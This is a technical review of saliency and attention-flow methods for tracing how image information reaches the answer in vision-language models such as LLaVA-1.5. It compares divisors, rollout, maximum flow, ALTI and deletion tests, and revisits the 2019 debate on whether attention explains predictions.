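As described earlier, two papers by Yin, Si and Wang place the main visual-to-text flow of LLaVA-1.5-7B in different layers. The divisor matters for this disagreement. *Lifting the Veil* aims to make models faster by removing image tokens. It uses multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and Sci-VQA, which the model answers with a letter.

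For each layer, Yin and colleagues summed the visual-to-text scores and the image-to-image scores separately, then divided each sum by the number of image tokens. Their printed visual-to-text formula reverses the indices, so this account assumes the intended order. By this measure, the visual-to-text flow was larger in layers 1 to 3, and the image-to-image flow was larger in layers 8 to 16. They interpreted the later pattern as image tokens pooling the information they had not yet passed on.

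This divisor favours the image-to-image flow. Under the causal mask, the number of image tokens that can attend to a given image token falls from 576 for the first to one for the last. On average, an image token has about 288 links to image tokens, counting the link to itself, and 40 links to text tokens. If every link had the same score, the image-to-image flow would be about seven times as large.

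The early result is therefore more reliable than the later one. The visual-to-text flow leads in layers 1 to 3, which means its average link is more than seven times as strong as the average image-to-image link. Averaging over links would widen that lead. The later result could reverse if averaged this way. Suppose that in layer 10 the average visual-to-text link scores 0.003 and the average image-to-image link scores 0.001. Dividing by the number of image tokens gives 0.12 for the visual-to-text flow and 0.29 for the image-to-image flow, so the image-to-image flow leads even though its average link is a third as strong.

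The size of this bias depends on prompt length. Yin and colleagues put image tokens at 77% of the input, which leaves about 172 other tokens. If 35 of those are the system prompt, the question and its options take up about 137, and the bias is closer to a factor of two.

They backed their account with three further tests.

They stopped question tokens from attending to image tokens in either the first five or the last five layers, then measured how often the answer stayed the same and how much the five most likely tokens overlapped. Blocking the first five layers changed the output far more than blocking the last five, and blocking links from the image to random tokens had little effect. But this model's last five layers are layers 28 to 32, so the comparison can't show whether layers 1 to 3 matter more than layers 8 to 15, which is what the two papers disagree about.

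**The bias ratio.** For this test they used the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B and blocked one flow at a time, in every second layer. The ratio is

$$D_\ell=\log\frac{E_{vv,\ell}}{E_{vt,\ell}}$$

where $E_{vv,\ell}$ is the drop in overlap among the top five tokens after blocking image-to-image links in layer $\ell$, and $E_{vt,\ell}$ is the drop after blocking visual-to-text links. $D$ was about −0.5 in shallow layers and approached 1.2 in deep ones. Since each test blocks a whole flow, the averaging rule can't affect it. But a ratio conceals how big the effects are. Drops of 0.33% and 0.1% give a $D$ of 1.2, and so do drops of 33% and 10%. In their supplement, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking image-to-image links in deep layers has minimal impact on predictions. So $D$ supports the claim that the image-to-image flow matters more than the visual-to-text flow in those layers, but not that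 it matters much.

The paper's pruning method, HiMAP, removes half of the image tokens at layer 2, keeping those that the question attends to most. At layer 8 it removes three quarters of the rest, keeping those that matter most to other image tokens. That leaves 72 of the original 576. The pruning cut computation by about 65% for captions and open-ended answers and by about 75% for short answers, with almost no loss of accuracy. On A-OKVQA, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.2% with pruning and 76.6% without.

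When Yin and colleagues ranked tokens at layer 2 by image-to-image attention instead of attention from the question, accuracy on A-OKVQA fell to 71.7%. Attention from the question is therefore a better guide to which tokens to keep at that depth, but the question may not have absorbed the image by then, because the model can still read from 288 image tokens. For captions, at least, the model was still using many of its image tokens after layer 8, since pruning there lowered the Flickr30k score from 50.9 to 47.2, while pruning at layer 15 gave 51.3.

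### The 0.03% figure

*Lifting the Veil* reports that image tokens have only 0.03% of the importance of instruction tokens. The metric sums the scores on all links that leave a group of tokens, whichever position they lead to, and divides by the number of tokens in the group. The 0.03% therefore compares an average image token with an average instruction token.

Averaging per token exaggerates the gap between image and instruction tokens, but a large gap remains when the figure is converted to totals. With 576 image tokens and 40 instruction tokens, 0.03% per token becomes about 0.4% for the whole group. With 137 instruction tokens, it becomes about 0.1%.

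A bigger problem is that colour information the "door" token received from the image counts as a contribution from the text, as it does with last-layer scores. Matching an answer to its letter also counts as a text contribution. Yin and colleagues don't state which layers the 0.03% covers, though the balance between image and text contributions varies a lot with depth.

So the figure can support the claim that most individual image tokens have little direct effect, which is a reasonable basis for pruning, but not the claim that the answer barely depends on the image. For example, one A-OKVQA question asks what is in a motorcyclist's mouth, and the prompt alone doesn't settle whether it is a toothpick, food, a popsicle stick or a cigarette.

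### "ClearSight": averaging over links

*ClearSight*, which aims to reduce hallucinated objects, divides each flow by its number of links, not counting the image-to-image links that the causal mask forbids. It uses this measure to show that the visual-to-text flow matters most in layers 8 to 15 on POPE questions. Wang and colleagues use the same rule, as does *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*.

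For raw attention, the paper compares totals instead of averages. The image has 576 tokens and the system prompt has 35, so unequal numbers can't explain why the image gets less total attention than the system prompt in the middle layers.

To test whether the model attends too little to the image in these layers, Yin and colleagues changed the attention scores in layers 8 to 15, in the half of the heads that attend most to the image. Before the softmax, they multiplied the scores from text tokens to image tokens by 1.15 and those from text tokens to the system prompt by 0.9. This raised accuracy on POPE by 1.8 to 3.2 percentage points across three models and three levels of difficulty. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the change helped in layers 10 to 15 but had little effect in layers 0 to 5 or 20 to 25.

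This is decent evidence that the middle layers are a good place to intervene, but the method also turns attention away from the system prompt, so it changes two things at once. As written, the formula can also lower attention to an image token when its score is negative. For example, a score of −2 becomes −2.3.

Gains on POPE also need care because a model can sometimes score higher by answering "yes" more often. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive decoding, a different approach that compares the model's normal predictions with those it makes from a distorted input. One such method raised accuracy on a set of POPE questions from 87.1% to 88.6%, partly through a general push towards "yes", which rose from 39.2% to 46.4% of answers. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" 54% of the time, the same method raised that share to 63.3% and accuracy fell.

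That can't be the whole explanation for *ClearSight*. On POPE questions about A-OKVQA images with randomly chosen objects, the change lowered the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B found from 87.7% to 86.6%, but raised the share of its "yes" answers that were right from 87.6% to 91.7%. The model therefore answered "yes" less often, and its accuracy still rose from 87.6% to 89.4%.

### Why the two papers disagree

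| | "Lifting the Veil" | "ClearSight" |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A-OKVQA and Sci-VQA, answered with a letter | POPE, answered yes or no |
| Divisor | Number of image tokens | Number of links |
| Visual-to-text flow most prominent | Layers 1 to 3 | Layers 8 to 15 |

The choice of divisor can explain part of the disagreement. With the same scores, the largest flow in layers 8 to 15 can be image-to-image under the first rule and visual-to-text under the second.

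The choice of divisor can't explain all of the difference between the two papers' results. For any one prompt, changing the divisor multiplies a flow's whole curve by a constant. That can lift the visual-to-text curve above the image-to-image curve, but it can't move the peak of the visual-to-text curve from layer 2 to layer 10. Averaging over prompts of different lengths could shift the peak somewhat, because the two rules weight long and short prompts differently. Any remaining difference must come from the questions, the prompts or the code. Neither paper applies both rules to the same data, so we can't isolate the cause by comparing them.

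Studies that don't rely on saliency mostly place the fusion of image and text in the middle layers. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HiDrop*, paired the same instruction with different images in LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared the instruction's hidden states. The states were almost the same in the shallow layers, and they put the start of real fusion at about layer 9. Their measure, cosine similarity, could miss a small change that later layers use. But *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that general performance stays the same or improves slightly when image tokens skip the first six layers.

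Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *VisiPruner* that text tokens need something to attend to, which could explain why blocking the first five layers did so much damage even if little happens there. When they blocked attention to the image in layers 1 and 2 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, fell from 61.95% to 57.41%. When they instead moved all the attention on the image to a single, randomly chosen image token, accuracy was 61.98%. One random patch can hardly replace the whole image, so the damage probably came from disrupting the attention pattern rather than from losing image information.

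This could also explain the high saliency in layers 1 to 3. A link gets a high score if changing its weight disturbs the model and so changes the loss, whether or not the link carries information about the image. The two groups share several researchers, including Fan, so their results are not fully independent. Still, for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the case for the middle layers is currently stronger.

### What a saliency profile should state

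Two profiles are comparable only if their authors give enough detail to convert one into the other:

- **The divisor and the token counts.** Giving the total for each flow along with its number of links is enough, because readers can then work out either average themselves.
- **The order of the indices,** and whether image-to-image links include the link from each token to itself.
- **How they combined prompts.** Averaging each prompt first gives all prompts equal weight. Pooling the links gives a prompt with 100 text tokens five times the weight of one with 20.
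- **The full prompt format,** including any answer options and the requested form of reply, with the dataset and the number of examples.
- **The loss and the treatment of heads,** since both affect the scores before any averaging.
- **The layer numbering.** Some papers start at 0 and others at 1, which matters when the claim is about layers 1 to 3.

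## Joining the layers into complete routes

A single-layer flow measures one step, and the text-mediated route takes at least two. Measuring the two steps separately doesn't show whether they connect. Suppose that in layer 10 "door" puts half of its attention on the image and the question mark puts none there. In layer 20 the target position puts half of its attention on the question mark and none on "door". If no information passes from "door" to the question mark between those layers, no image information reaches the target position through the text. Yet the visual-to-text flow and the text-to-target flow are both 0.5, the same as if the target position had attended to "door" instead.

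To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to follow individual tokens from layer to layer. Analysts usually do this by representing the model as a graph, with one node per token per layer and a link wherever one position receives information from another. A route is a chain of links from an image token in the first layer to the target position in the last. Methods differ in how they score and combine routes.

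### Products and pipes

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods. The first, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer to get one attention matrix $A_\ell$. It then adds the residual connection, through which a position keeps what it already holds:

$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5A_\ell + 0.5I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each position keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from attention. Multiplying the matrices joins the layers:

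$$R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1$$

The entry $R(p,v)$ is token $v$'s share of the final state at the target position $p$. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each chain from $v$ to $p$ and adds the results.

Rollout assumes that each position passes on information in the same proportions it holds it. If "door" is one fifth image content after layer 10, then whatever the target position later takes from "door" is also one fifth image content. An attention head can be more selective, because its value matrix may pass on the door's colour and drop the rest, or the reverse. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward layers and the content of the value vectors, and it weights all heads equally.

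The second method treats the entries of $\hat{A}_\ell$ as capacities, which limit how much can flow through each connection. A route can carry no more than its smallest capacity, and whatever flows into an intermediate node must flow out. A standard algorithm then finds the maximum flow, the largest amount that can travel between an image token and the target position.

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as $O(dn^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for maximum flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. For a LLaVA prompt with 32 layers and 640 tokens, these expressions come to about 13 million and 170 trillion. They describe how the amount of computation grows and don't predict running times, but the gap explains why few people use maximum flow on long inputs. The rollout figure applies when an analyst computes only the target position's row, and multiplying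 the full matrices takes more computation.

### A two-layer example

Take one image token $v$, one text token $t$ and the target position $p$. In both layers, $t$ attends to $v$ and itself with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and $p$ attends to $v$, $t$ and itself with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The image token comes first, so it can attend only to itself. Adding the residual connection gives

$$\hat{A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0\\0.05&0.25&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

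Three chains lead from $v$ to $p$:

| Chain | Route | Rollout (product) | Maximum flow (narrowest link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ reads $v$ in layer 2 | Direct | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $p$ reads $v$ in layer 1 and keeps it | Direct | 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 | 0.05 |
| $t$ reads $v$ in layer 1, then $p$ reads $t$ in layer 2 | Text-mediated | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | | **0.135** | **0.30** |

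Rollout gives 0.085 to the direct route and 0.05 to the text-mediated route. Maximum flow gives 0.10 and 0.20, respectively, so which route dominates depends on the method.

Rollout and maximum flow disagree because rollout multiplies the weights along a chain, while maximum flow counts only the smallest. A direct chain has only one low weight. Its other step is staying in place, which has a weight of 1 or 0.7, so the product is close to the smallest weight. The text-mediated chain has two fairly low weights, 0.2 and 0.25, so rollout gives it 0.05 while maximum flow gives it 0.2.

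Rollout and maximum flow make different assumptions about what $t$ passes to $p$. Rollout assumes that $p$ receives a representative sample of $t$'s content, one fifth of which is image content. Maximum flow assumes that the link from $t$ to $p$ can carry all of $t$'s image content before it carries anything else, so its result is closer to an upper limit on the image content that reaches $p$. The attention weights don't show which assumption is more accurate.

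Rollout's ranking of the routes also depends on depth. With a third identical layer, rollout gives 0.11 to the direct route and 0.125 to the text-mediated route, reversing the two-layer ranking. The extra layer increases the number of direct chains from two to three and the number of text-mediated chains from one to three. A 32-layer model would have 32 direct chains and 496 through $t$.

Last-layer scores count image content in a text token as text, and rollout does fix this fault. In the second layer of the example, $p$ puts 0.5 of its attention on $t$ and 0.1 on $v$. Rollout traces what $t$ had already received from the image and assigns 0.375 to $t$, 0.135 to $v$ and the remaining 0.49 to $p$ itself.

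### Splitting the product by route

In a real prompt there are too many chains to list, but group masks can separate them. For a set of positions $G$, let $D_G$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each position in $G$ and a 0 for every other position. Then

$$R_G=(D_G\hat{A}_LD_G)\cdots(D_G\hat{A}_1D_G)$$

adds up only the chains that stay inside $G$ at every layer. With $V$ for the image tokens and $T$ for the text tokens, the image's score at the target position splits into three parts:

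$$\text{direct}=\sum_{v\in V}R_{V\cup\{p\}}(p,v)$$

$$\text{text-mediated}=\sum_{v\in V}\left[R_{V\cup T\cup\{p\}}(p,v)-R_{V\cup\{p\}}(p,v)\right]$$

$$\text{other}=\sum_{v\in V}\left[R(p,v)-R_{V\cup T\cup\{p\}}(p,v)\right]$$

In the two-layer example, masking out $t$ reduces the total from 0.135 to 0.085, so the text-mediated part is 0.05. The rows should not be rescaled after masking, because that would strengthen the remaining links and the parts would no longer add up to the original total.

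The third part contains chains that pass through system or special tokens, such as the "ASSISTANT" label that Kim and colleagues found to be a main recipient of image information. It also includes chains that pass through both "door" and "ASSISTANT". If the third part is large, the analyst should put those tokens in their own group before comparing the other two routes.

The maximum flow always has a single total, but the amounts along individual chains may not be uniquely determined. Suppose that by layer 20 up to 0.3 can reach the target position directly and up to 0.5 can reach it through the text, while the link carrying the target position's state to layer 21 has a capacity of 0.6. The total is then 0.6, and the direct part could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3.

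Adding the maximum flows from individual image tokens can overstate the flow from the whole image, because two tokens may depend on the same link and each separate calculation would count that link's full capacity. To measure the total flow, an analyst can connect all the image tokens to one extra node and solve for the maximum flow from that node to the target position.

### The first tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods in 2020 on a small text model with six layers. The model had to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, so after "the key to the cabinets" it needed to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. They then compared the attention-based rankings with this ranking and with one based on input gradients. The table gives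 the average rank correlations in the last layer, over 2,000 sentences.

| Compared with | Raw attention | Rollout | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Input gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Joining the layers clearly helped here, although raw attention in the first layer alone already reached 0.69 in the word-replacement test. The correlations with input gradients were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 on DistilBERT, a larger pre-trained model tested on the sentiment of 100 sentences.

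Both models were encoders, in which every token can attend to every other token. Abnar and Zuidema warned that a causal mask would bias both methods towards the start of the sequence and advised correcting for how many positions each token can attend to.

### Drift towards the first token

The bias builds up because each multiplication moves some of the score towards the start of the sequence, and the causal mask prevents it from moving back. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proved that in a model with causal attention and no residual connections, every token's context converges on the first token as depth grows, whatever the tokens mean. Stacking 32 copies of the layer from the two-layer example gives $v$ a rollout score of 0.998, only because $v$ comes first.

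In LLaVA, the drift moves score from the image and the question to the system prompt, which comes before both. It also raises the image's score relative to the question's, so a large image share under rollout may partly reflect the order of the prompt.

Residual connections slow the drift, so their weight matters. Rollout's fixed half is a guess about how much attention changes a hidden state relative to what was already there. More generally, the matrix could be

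$$\hat{A}_\ell=\lambda_\ell A_\ell+(1-\lambda_\ell)I$$

In the two-layer example, setting $\lambda=1$ (no residual connection) gives 0.14 for the direct route and 0.20 for the text-mediated one. With the same attention weights and $\lambda=0.2$, the values are 0.038 and 0.008, so the choice of $\lambda$ can change which route appears larger.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated a separate $\lambda$ for each layer from the vectors that the attention and residual branches produce. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the influence that rollout assigns to each position with the influence they measured in pre-trained language models. The average distance between the two was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections and 0.09 for rollout with the per-layer $\lambda$. The per-layer estimates also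 cut the distance by about 85% relative to rollout with $\lambda$ fixed at one half.

This is strong evidence against the fixed half, at least for text models. But the profiles were averages over many texts, so they test the effect of position and don't show whether the method finds the right tokens in a particular prompt. The gain may not come from $\lambda$ alone, because for models with rotary position encodings, the type LLaVA uses, Herasimchyk and colleagues also built the value and output matrices into the weights. They also proved that any fixed positive $\lambda$ still leads to collapse onto the first token if the model is deep enough.

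### Bringing in the answer

Rollout gives the same scores whether the analyst asks about the answer "red" or "blue", because the attention weights are the same for both. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that rollout reveals routing inside a model and doesn't measure a token's influence on the prediction.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, addressed this by weighting every link with a gradient. For each layer they compute

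$$\bar{A}_\ell=\text{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A_{h,\ell}\odot A_{h,\ell})^{+}\right]$$

where $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's score and the plus sign replaces negative products with zero. A relevancy matrix $R$ starts as the identity and grows layer by layer:

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}_\ell R$$

Heads that don't affect the answer now get little weight. Links that work against the answer are excluded, whereas rollout adds them to the total as if they helped.

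The method also covers models that process image and text in separate streams and exchange information through cross-attention, such as LXMERT. It keeps one table for each pair of streams. When text tokens read from one another, the update

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+\bar{A}^{tt}R^{ti}$$

passes along the image information that they already hold. This is how the later steps of a text-mediated route enter the total. A model that puts image and text in one sequence, like LLaVA, needs only a single table and the first update rule.

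Since $R+\bar{A}R=(I+\bar{A})R$, the result is still a product of layer matrices, and group masks can split it by route in the same way. However, the split depends on the scale of the gradients. A direct chain contains one link between different positions, while a text-mediated chain contains at least two, so making every gradient ten times smaller shrinks the direct route about tenfold and the text-mediated route about a hundredfold.

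In the two-layer example, setting all gradients to 1 gives 0.34 for the direct route and 0.20 for the text-mediated route, the same ratio as rollout. Setting them all to 0.1 gives 0.021 and 0.002. The gradient of a probability shrinks as the model's confidence rises, so switching to it from the gradient of a logit could make the text-mediated route seem to disappear, even though the model's computation is the same.

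The product also counts later layers twice, because each link's gradient already includes their effect. The scores may still rank tokens well, but they no longer estimate how much deleting a route would change the answer.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, made similar changes to maximum flow. In their main variant, a link's capacity is the positive part of its weight times its gradient, averaged over heads, so the flow depends on the answer. They also dealt with the problem of multiple solutions. When they reversed the links, the maximum stayed the same but the individual flows differed in every case they tried.

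They add a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow through a link approaches zero or the link's capacity. The penalty leaves exactly one best solution, so the scores are reproducible, but they don't describe the model any better. If the direct part could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the barrier selects one value in that range for mathematical reasons.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that their scores are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a total fairly among contributors. They define the total for a set of tokens as the sum of those tokens' flows in one solution, so each token's Shapley value is its own flow by construction. The proof doesn't address what the model would do without that token.

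The optimization takes longer as the number of tokens grows, and an image adds hundreds in a vision-language model. The published formulas also set capacities without adding the identity matrix, so a position can keep its content only through attention to itself.

### Measuring vectors instead of weights

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, which replaces the attention weights with a measure of how each source affects the resulting vector.

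For each position $i$, they divide the output of the attention block, $y_i$, into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each source $j$, apart from some constant terms. That vector combines the attention weights of all heads with the value and output matrices and the normalization step. The vector for the position itself also includes the residual connection. A source's contribution depends on how close its vector lies to the output:

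$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)}$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. If the output is (3, 1) and two sources supply (3, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), the output has a length of 4, and the sources are 0.5 and 3.5 away from it. Subtracting these distances from 4 gives scores of 3.5 and 0.5, or 88% and 12% after rescaling. The first source would get 88% even if its attention weight were only 0.2.

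ALTI then multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does. It doesn't need rollout's fixed weight of one half for the residual connection, because the vectors already include that connection. It also accounts for the length and direction of the value vectors.

ALTI still assumes that information blends proportionally from layer to layer, leaves out the feed-forward layers, and gives the same scores for every possible answer. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and note that gradient methods can distinguish between answers. They derived the formula for models that normalize after attention, so LLaVA, which normalizes before it, needs a slightly different version.

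### Why the layers must stay in order

Some newer methods average attention over layers and use a single graph with one node per token. FlowTracer (Dong, Li and colleagues, *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, 2026) does this to find the tokens that matter most in a language model's written reasoning.

The attention weights a token gives to others sum to 1, but the weights it receives can have almost any sum. Influence traced forward through the graph can therefore grow or shrink just because many or few tokens attend to a given token. Dong and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the outgoing links to sum to 1, and they count only chains that end at the answer. On school mathematics problems, masking attention to the 20% of tokens with the highest flow changed 45.9% of a 4-billion-parameter text model's answers, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the lowest flow.

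The single graph is less suitable for separating direct and text-mediated routes. If the target position attends to "door" only in layer 5, and "door" attends to the image only in layer 15, no image information can reach the target position through "door". The averaged graph still contains both links, so the route looks open, whereas rollout correctly assigns it zero.

### Deletion and insertion tests

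Researchers mostly compare these methods by changing the input. In a deletion test, they remove tokens from highest score to lowest and track the probability the model gives its original answer. If the scores are good, the probability drops quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the tokens in the same order, so a larger area is better.

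Some text studies instead report the average drop in probability after removing fixed shares of the top-ranked tokens, under names such as comprehensiveness or AOPC. For these measures, higher is better. The measures below use different scales, so their values are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model and data | Measure | Raw attention | Rollout | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
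| Chefer and colleagues | ViT, ImageNet photographs | Area under deletion curve (lower is better) | 23.99 | 20.05 | 17.32 |
| *GLIMPSE* | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, questions about images | Area over the first 30% of patches deleted (lower is better) | 0.723 | 0.901 | 0.617 |
| Azarkhalili and Libbrecht | Text classifier, film reviews | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.498 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | BERT, film reviews | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | not reported | 0.09 | 0.308 |

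Rollout did better than raw attention in the image and text classifiers but much worse in the large vision-language model. There, restoring the 5% of patches that rollout ranked highest gave an insertion score of −0.089, meaning the model was less confident on average than with the blurred image alone. Separately, *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rollout did worse than the paper's own method on Qwen3-VL-8B.

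Gradient weighting alone didn't solve the problem in the large model. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.896 on the same deletion test with all 64 layers and 0.719 with only the last 12. *GLIMPSE* attributes the difference to noise that builds up with depth. Dropping the early layers may produce a better heat map, but it is a bad way to measure routes because it has the same fault as last-layer scores.

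In the text experiments, maximum flow with plain attention weights scored 0.313 on film reviews, below raw attention. Adding gradients raised the score to 0.498, so most of the improvement came from the new capacities. On Yelp reviews, however, the gradient version scored 0.429, below the 0.443 of a method that propagates relevance backwards through the network. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest slang and typing errors as the reason, but they didn't test this.

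Ferrando and colleagues replaced only the distance measure in ALTI with the length of each source's vector, and kept the multiplication across layers. Comprehensiveness for BERT on short film reviews fell from 0.30 to 0.134, so a good measure within each layer matters a great deal, even when the method for joining layers stays the same. Neither ALTI nor Generalized Attention Flow was tested on a vision-language model in these experiments.

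Chefer and colleagues used 10,000 questions to test models that answer questions about images. When they removed LXMERT's image tokens from least to most relevant, accuracy held up well even after more than 80% were gone. They also found that removing every image token didn't reduce accuracy to zero, because the models could still make reasonable guesses from the question. A flat deletion curve can therefore mean either that the ranking is bad or that the answer didn't need the image.

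The tests have other weaknesses. Redundancy distorts their results, as it does saliency scores, because removing one of two patches that show the same red may change nothing. Large deletions also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) removes at most 30% of the image. Finally, the tests use only the ranking of the tokens, so a method that gives many tokens similar scores can score worse when a little noise reorders them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports this problem with its own method.

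The main problem with using deletion and insertion tests to choose between routes is that the results depend only on the order of the scores. In the two-layer example, rollout gives $p$, $t$ and $v$ scores of 0.49, 0.375 and 0.135, and maximum flow gives them 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The order is the same, so the two methods would get identical deletion and insertion results even though they differ on which route carried the image information. Removing $v$ closes both routes, so an experimenter has to leave $v$ in place and block the links to find out which route the model used.

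## Why attention can misstate influence

The result depends on the scores for single links, however carefully an analyst joins the layers, and most of those scores start from attention weights. A link can have a large weight and still hardly affect the answer. This can happen for several separate reasons, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

### The 2019 debate

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions years before LLaVA existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify a text, answer a question about it, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

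By one argument, attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

One study compared the ranking of words in each text by attention weight with rankings by gradient and by how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. On IMDb film reviews, the attention ranking had a correlation of about 0.37 with the gradient ranking and 0.30 with the removal ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 when a simple layer that processes each word separately replaced the recurrent network.

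For the other test, they kept the trained model and changed only its attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and often the prediction barely changed. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Many of these searches came close to the largest possible difference. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, however, moving attention away from a few telling words did change the prediction, probably because those words decide such cases.

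Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections. First, a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, so weights invented for one text aren't a fair alternative to the learned ones, because a trained model might never produce them. Second, finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average IMDb review has 179 words that feed into a single number, which means many different weightings will give the same number.

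They then ran four tests of their own. F1 in the table is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Test | What they did | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Trained models that had to weight every word equally | F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes |
| Random starts | Trained eight models from different starting points | Weights were stable for short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes |
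| Guide | Gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word alone | On IMDb, F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal ones and 0.700 with adversarial ones |
| Trained adversary | Trained a whole second model to make the same predictions with different weights | On IMDb, F1 was 0.906, and the weights differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69 |

On the news data, the model hardly needs its attention layer, so changing the attention weights can't show whether attention explains the model's predictions. The guide test suggests that trained weights do carry some information about which words matter. But the trained adversary confirms a weaker form of the original finding, that a real model can reach the same predictions with quite different weights.

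*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the trained adversary has to copy the first model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which pushes it towards similar weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the method did not produce different weights for question answering or inference. Attention may be easy to manipulate mainly when the task is to choose between two labels.

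Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction. They defend attention mainly as plausible, and say their results should caution anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation. Flow decomposition is meant to describe how information moved through the model, so it has to be faithful, and a defence of attention as plausible gives it little support.

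The 2019 numbers don't apply to LLaVA, because those classifiers used attention only once, just before the output. In LLaVA, changing the weights in layer 10 also changes the states that every later layer receives. But the cause that Jain and Wallace suspected is also present in LLaVA. Attention weights apply to hidden states, which may already mix information from many words, but a heat map shows the weights as if they applied to the words themselves. A transformer mixes information across positions in every layer, so its heat maps can be misread in the same way.

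### A large weight on a short vector

A head multiplies each weight by a vector before it adds anything up. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of position $j$ after the head's output matrix. They propose measuring $\lVert\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, the length of what each position contributes, instead of $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

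Suppose the target position attends to three tokens, and the vectors have only two entries:

| Source | Weight | $f(x)$ | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background patch | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| Patch of red door | 0.1 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| The word "door" | 0.3 | (−1, 0) | (−0.3, 0) | 0.3 |

The background patch has six times the weight of the door patch but contributes less, because its vector is ten times shorter.

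A vector's length can also misstate its influence. The background patch and the word "door" each contribute a vector of length 0.3, but the two cancel, so the head's output of (0, 0.5) comes entirely from the link with the smallest weight. Ferrando and colleagues add that the usual measure of length squares every entry, so a few dimensions with abnormally large values can dominate it.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a text encoder with 144 heads. In a typical head, the lengths of $f(x)$ varied by about 22% around their average, which is far too little for a vector with a weight of 0.1 to contribute more than one with a weight of 0.6. But in the head with the widest spread, the longest vector was 13 times the length of the shortest.

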